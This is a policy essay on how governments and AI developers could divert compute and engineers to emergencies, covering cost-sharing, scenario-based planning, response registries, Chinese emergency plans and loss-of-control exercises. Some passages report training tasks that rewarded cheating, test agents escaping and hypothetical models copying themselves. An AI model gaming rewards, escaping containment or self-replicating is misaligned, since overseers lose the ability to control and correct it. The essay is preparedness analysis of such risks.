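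In an emergency, a government has to choose between displacing AI research and adding to the computing capacity available for it. Renting existing chips for a fixed period adds the least capacity. If new equipment is unavoidable, the government could own it and later give it to hospitals, universities or public safety institutes. This would still increase the world's computing power, but wouldn't automatically give the leading developers more of it.

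### How to reduce or share the cost

Protecting safety teams is the least demanding remedy. The British exemption for patients in experimental treatments is a precedent for deciding that some research must continue even in a severe emergency. Similarly, when OpenAI restored work after the Hugging Face attack, it moved safety and alignment projects to its more secure environments first. A developer could name the people it needs to test its current models and lend only the others. But the best responder may be on the protected list. An exception for a few days of remote advice would be reasonable, but a transfer for months would leave the safety team without the person the list was meant to keep there.

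Sharing the emergency work among developers would make helping less of a competitive risk, but it can increase the total research time lost. Suppose the emergency needs compute equal to 40% of one developer's research capacity for 10 weeks. If four developers of equal size each contribute 10%, each loses one week of research. If each also needs two weeks to restart, the combined loss is 12 weeks, compared with 6 if one developer did all the work and had the same restart time. If none has to interrupt a major run, the combined loss is only 4 weeks. Sharing works best when the contributions are small enough to come from spare or low-priority computing.

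Countries could also share the burden. Canada, Kenya and Poland don't have to contribute as many chips as an American developer, but richer countries without leading developers could pay for part of the response or send engineers. Otherwise the developer's home country would bear most of the delay, and its government would have more reason to refuse the next request.

Payment can replace lost income but not lost time. Payment would matter most to a smaller developer that could not afford to turn customers away. Paying for the chips and staff used would be safer than paying for claimed research losses, because outsiders would struggle to check how valuable an abandoned experiment was. Even a funder with full access to its own accounts can have trouble estimating its losses, as the British trials show. CRUK put the pandemic's likely cost to its trials at £1 million to £4 million over five years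 and called the estimate difficult.

Time limits stop a temporary diversion from continuing out of habit, but a fixed date could take engineers away from a hospital halfway through a repair. Anthropic's approach in April was more flexible because each team returned once it had met set criteria. A combination would probably work best, with help ending after, say, four weeks unless the affected countries showed that an essential service still depended on it. The developer should also decide which research restarts first before it stops anything, so that researchers don't have to wait for a committee to work through hundreds of requests.

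A joint slowdown would best protect the competitive position of a developer that helps in an emergency. If every leading developer reduced training by the same amount, none would gain from refusing to help. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development, and Anthropic wrote in August that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry.

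A coordinated slowdown is much harder to arrange than the other remedies. Competitors would need legal permission to coordinate, and American companies would want Chinese ones to take part. Responders could confirm how much compute they had received, but not whether a developer was secretly training a model on the rest of its compute. Trump's refusal to slow down makes a US-led agreement unlikely for now. A slowdown that lasted only as long as a declared emergency might be easier to accept, because each government would know when it ended, but governments would still need a way to check compliance.

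### Whether an emergency buys time for caution

A diversion could plausibly make AI development safer. It would slow training just after people had seen what could go wrong, and events in 2026 suggest that developers can use such time well. In April Anthropic stopped changing its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating. OpenAI used its 11 days in September to repair weaknesses that had let test agents escape. These benefits were reported by the companies themselves. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems but said they had not verified all the fixes.

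The opposing argument is that these pauses helped because the companies used them for their own safety work. In an outside emergency, the same people would be repairing hospitals instead. Governments would press for more capable models with fewer restrictions, and developers would want to make up the lost weeks afterwards. Public alarm would not necessarily lead to caution either. Trump rejected a slowdown days after OpenAI warned federal agencies about its agents' behaviour.

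An emergency can give a safety team more time to study the next model or put it further behind, depending largely on who leaves their normal work. In the basic case, training falls six weeks behind. If the safety team stays at full strength, it gains six weeks to study the next model before it is ready. But if 70% of the safety team leaves for the same ten weeks, it loses seven weeks of work. That puts it a week further behind the model it was supposed to test than it would have been without the emergency, not counting the time its members need to get back up to speed.

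## Preparing before an emergency

A developer would probably make better choices about which people to release if it decided before an emergency rather than during one. Canada, Kenya and Poland, in the invented case, would probably also do better to settle questions in advance, such as who approves the help and who gets it first. But nobody knows which emergency to prepare for. So far, governments can draw on a planning method that researchers have tried on a small scale, several proposals, and working arrangements from other fields.

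### Planning without a forecast

Governments often rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the ones at the top. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, people can spread without having symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that ranking works badly for AI, because experts' forecasts differ so widely. It recommends capability-based planning, which means testing possible capabilities against many scenarios to choose the ones a government needs. Armed forces and disaster agencies already plan this way.

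The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: cyberattacks using AI, biological attacks using AI, loss of human control over AI, and concentration of power through AI. Three questions, each with two possible answers, divide each class into eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI takes the decisive step alone or a person approves it. The researchers look for a scenario that fits each combination, and if several fit, they take the most severe.

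The questions stop planners from filling the library with scenarios about the threat they already worry about. Of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier US list of emergency capabilities, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list. But the choice of questions also affects which scenarios planners include. None of the three cyber questions covers whether the victims live in the developer's own country, so a government planning for diversion would need to add that question.

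An ability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system's compute. Raters assess each ability in each scenario on five points:

- **Applicable:** does the emergency create a need for it?
- **Effectiveness, from 1 to 3:** would it make a negligible difference, help partly or change the course of the crisis?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?
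- **Externalities, from 1 to 3:** would using it cost only money and effort, or cause significant or severe harm to others?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?

### Rating one ability

Suppose the ability is to move an AI developer's compute to foreign cyber agencies within two days. The scenarios and ratings below are invented.

| | Attack on hospitals and water utilities | Attack through a flaw that only the developer's model can find | A model escapes and copies itself |
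|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effectiveness | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Necessary | No | Yes | No |
| Externalities | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deployable | No | No | No |

In the attack on hospitals and water utilities, the extra compute would help find flaws but could not recover encrypted patient records. The agencies could also use a downloadable model, so they would not need the ability to divert compute. But if only the developer's model could find the flaw, the extra compute could determine the outcome. With the escaped model, the new chips might run more copies of the system causing the damage. The agencies could never use diverted compute without preparation, because vetting, contracts and export permission would take more than two days.

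A government then chooses a decision rule that reflects what it wants.

| Rule | What an ability needs to pass | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | 1 of 3 |
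| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival | 0 of 3 |

A government would probably prepare this ability if it wanted abilities with many uses, but might give it lower priority if it would fund only those that end a crisis.

The method could overrate the ability because raters assume that the other abilities needed afterwards, such as crews to install the fixes, are already in place. In the earlier example of the pumping stations, extra compute saved almost no time because there were too few crews. A government should therefore look for the slowest step as well as the highest rating.

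### Why coordination came out on top

In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. Getting government institutions to act and taking joint action with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, getting institutions to act passed in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use passed in 32%, which would be one scenario against nine in a library of 28. These results are plausible because most responses need coordination, but coordination rarely ends a crisis by itself.

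If the result holds up, a government could start improving coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. It could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check whom its officials know at AI developers, suppliers and foreign agencies. Both steps are cheap and might have got OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal to the right people sooner.

However, the evidence for the ranking is thin. The same small team built the library and rated the abilities, and it describes the specific ranking as tentative. Counting scenarios also tends to favour general abilities such as coordination. A full assessment would cover all 1,820 pairs of abilities and scenarios (65 × 28), preferably with several raters for each. The team experimented with AI models as raters but thinks researchers should first check them against human experts.

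The pilot also suggests that governments could improvise more of their response to a cyberattack than to a loss of control over an AI system. The gap between the abilities a scenario required and those a government could improvise was 36% for cyberattacks and 62% for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

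These ratings describe what a generic, competent government would need, so each country would have to check what it has. Britain already runs a national assessment of 23 response capabilities, but it has not named a body to work out what AI emergencies would require across departments. Kenya could use the same scenario library, because it draws on published sources rather than secret intelligence.

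### Making developers' plans visible

Governments can't coordinate well with AI developers without knowing what the developers intend to do. In the earlier paper on the coordination gap, Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm. The policies describe how a company will test a model and when it will hold one back, but they include much less about how the company would work with a cloud provider, a water utility or a rival developer if prevention failed.

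Companies underprepare partly because of cost. Everyone benefits from a well-prepared response, but a company that keeps engineers on standby pays for them itself. Uncertainty about what others will do makes the problem worse. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they wanted to avoid it.

Mengesha proposes a public Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. In the invented case, it might discover that both Californian developers relied on the same security firm to visit the water utilities,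 or that a cloud company planned to shut down the chips a developer had promised to Poland.

Good plans could help a company win government contracts or get access to public computing resources. A company might also have to put up a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. But the bond would give the company a reason to write a trigger so vague that nobody could prove it had been met. Companies could also file impressive plans that they couldn't carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems, though probably not all.

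A worldwide registry is unrealistic for now, so Mengesha suggests starting with one country, two allies or a single industry, and using procedures that others could adopt later. This would be quicker than waiting for a global agreement, but a registry that began with the US and Britain would do little for Kenya until Kenya could join.

### Emergency planning in China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that cover ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity.

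In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue that the early phases need more work. They want regulators to require each leading developer to state, in a frontier safety policy, which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Companies must already register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release, so regulators could add this requirement to an existing process.

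For the response phase, their suggestions include suspending access to a dangerous model, cutting off the chips of an AI system that is copying itself, and calling in outside experts whom the developer has already vetted. Having a list of vetted experts could also save time in a diversion. But the proposals mainly aim to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. Zhang and colleagues compare their priority to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. Helping another country in an emergency, for example by lending Chinese engineers to a Kenyan hospital, would need a separate plan.

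A frontier safety policy also works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for, and only if the company follows it. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for a legal requirement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so by December 2025.

Chinese regulators have shown that they can act quickly on a smaller problem. In early 2026 they restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. But restricting a product is much easier than moving chips and engineers to an emergency, so this is weak evidence that China could carry out a diversion quickly.

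### Plans and exercises for loss of control

A loss-of-control incident is one in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. US planning for loss of control began before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses it as one of three scenarios to examine whether the federal government could detect and prepare for urgent AI threats. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, sets out protocols for detecting an incident, escalating it to the right people and containing it.

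Somani and colleagues also recommend stronger protection for model weights. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion to keep a copy of the weights in Canada, because each extra copy is another that an attacker could steal. A sensible agreement would limit the number of copies and specify who pays to guard them.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The second kind calls for investing in resilience right away, to limit what an AI system could attack. The distinction also matters for diversion. If people could still regain control, lending responders a different model and more chips might help, but otherwise switching chips off might be safer than moving them.

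Exercises can show whether people would make such decisions in time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials on the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend a government response. The exercise is part of a RAND series in which participants face an acute crisis for US national or economic security. Running the same scenario several times lets researchers compare what different groups decide.

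This kind of exercise tests leaders' decisions, but a diversion could also fail because an account didn't work or nobody answered an email. An exercise for the invented case should therefore include the developer's night staff, its cloud provider and the Kenyan cyber agency. It should also include a real task, such as having a Kenyan analyst request access to a less restricted model and use it to check a harmless copy of a hospital's software. The organisers could time each step from the request to the first useful answer. No developer is known to have published such timings.

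### Whether a crisis would lead to agreement

Preparation matters even more if governments reach a serious agreement on AI only after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House think this is likely, because the US and China both want an advantage and companies know much more about their models than governments do. A crisis could make inaction more damaging, leave less time for objections and give a few officials unusual authority. The opportunity would be short, since attention fades and opponents regain influence.

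The hypothetical case would fall short on most of the four conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues link to lasting agreement: shared harm, a clear cause, existing institutions, and people with the authority to act. The US and China might suffer little harm, governments might argue for months over who was responsible, and no international body could give orders to the developers. The response could at least start with existing national cyber agencies.

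Governments could make better use of a crisis by preparing treaty texts beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits HFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling a treaty's scope, main duties and wording in advance, dividing the treaty into parts that governments can match to the crisis, and relying on existing bodies to enforce it where possible.

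The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a draft can save time, but weaker evidence that a crisis produces agreement, because it followed years of negotiation rather than a sudden disaster. It also amended a treaty that already had members and working procedures, which an AI treaty would lack. Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments postpone hard questions such as how to share the burden. That makes a draft easier to agree on, but governments should settle some of these questions before an attack starts, including who gets a developer's few available engineers.

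Several crises have produced little international cooperation. COVID-19 killed millions of people and harmed every major power, yet the Pandemic Agreement that followed contains no binding guidance on fair access to vaccines or lasting funding. Climate change has led to promises that fall short of the problem, and the WannaCry ransomware attack changed national policies much more than international ones. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these failures partly to disputed causes, weak institutions and conflicting interests.

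This explanation is reasonable, but it comes largely from the few cases it explains, so it still needs testing on new ones. The AI incidents of 2026 are a weak test because they did limited harm. The White House accord and the planned US-China incident channel came after some of them, but it is unclear how much the incidents contributed to either.

### The danger of hasty rules

A crisis can also produce bad rules that are hard to remove. The US Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act set end dates for 16 surveillance powers, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public learned of this only in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the power itself lapsed in 2020.

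Agreements written in haste can still succeed. Governments wrote the nuclear notification convention within months of Chernobyl, and it remains in force four decades later, though more time might have closed some of its gaps.

Drafting laws in advance would give legislators more time to find such gaps, but only if the drafts were public. Some of the PATRIOT Act's provisions drew on proposals that Congress had previously declined to pass, so a prepared text can also help pass unpopular powers when people are frightened. Governments should therefore publish drafts early enough for critics, courts and foreign partners to examine them before they are needed. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly want emergency powers to have predefined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency.

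End dates can do harm too. The US law on sharing information about cyber threats, for example, could expire during an attack. One solution is to keep the basic agreement in force, review it regularly, and put a short time limit on each use of it.

### What an advance agreement should contain

An agreement on diversion would probably need a deal between governments, plus contracts with developers and cloud companies. Most of its terms already exist in some form, but usually for other kinds of emergency.

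| Term | Closest existing example | Does it exist for diverting AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The World Health Organization's test for reporting outbreaks | None known |
| Lead body | The IAEA's emergency centre, ENISA for the EU cyber reserve | None known |
| Resources pledged | The EU's prepaid hours from security firms | Partly, through companies' own promises |
| Access for foreign defenders | Trusted access programmes | Partly, but the US can interrupt it |
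| Liability | Protection for helpers under the nuclear Assistance Convention | None known across borders |
| Oversight | Parliament's vote on British emergency regulations | Partly, through developers' conditions for access |
| End date | The 30-day limit on those regulations | None known |

The agreement could take effect when a national cyber agency confirms that an attack has stopped an essential service and that its own teams can't cope. The agency's request would immediately release a small package of help, but anything that interrupted a major training run would need a further decision. This would limit the disruption from a false alarm. Requiring a request would also avoid one objection to the UN's Emergency Platform, that outsiders could declare a crisis on a country's territory. Existing deadlines for reporting AI incidents are too long for those reports to serve as the trigger.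 Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Each country should name one office that can be reached at any hour, and the countries should agree on a lead body to decide who gets help first. That body could borrow the EU cyber reserve's criteria. Kenya should have a say in choosing the criteria, since it would have little influence once the American and Canadian governments were both asking for the same engineers.

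A developer's pledge of AI use would be easier to check in tokens than in dollars, because the developer sets the price. For example, it could pledge to process 10 billion tokens a day for 30 days, which would match the largest monthly use that OpenAI has reported for NATO. The developer could also promise to make ten engineers available for remote work within 24 hours and name them in advance, excluding anyone it needs for safety tests. The agreement should set the payment rate and specify whether cloud companies must keep chips available for the pledged work.

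**Access for foreign defenders.** The developer should vet foreign agencies in advance and test their accounts every few months. The US government would need to approve any necessary exports and promise not to cut off defenders during an emergency unless the model itself was causing serious harm. Because it might refuse to promise this, each agency should also keep a downloadable model on its own computers and practise using it.

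**Liability.** Engineers and their employers will hesitate to touch a damaged water system if a lawsuit over an honest mistake could ruin them. The agreement could protect them from lawsuits over reasonable mistakes but not reckless ones. The government that asked for help should compensate people harmed by reasonable mistakes, so that patients and water customers don't bear the cost of protecting the developer.

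The developer should log everything its model does on a damaged system, and an independent reviewer should have access to the logs. The reviewer could publish a report within 90 days, leaving out flaws that operators had not yet repaired. The report should cover which requests the lead body refused and whether the developer's safety research had resumed, because the companies and governments involved might prefer not to publicise either.

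The four-week limit suggested earlier, with its exception for essential services, could apply to each diversion. When the help ended, the developer would withdraw any special access and foreign agencies would delete temporary copies of the weights, but the hospitals and water utilities would keep the fixes.
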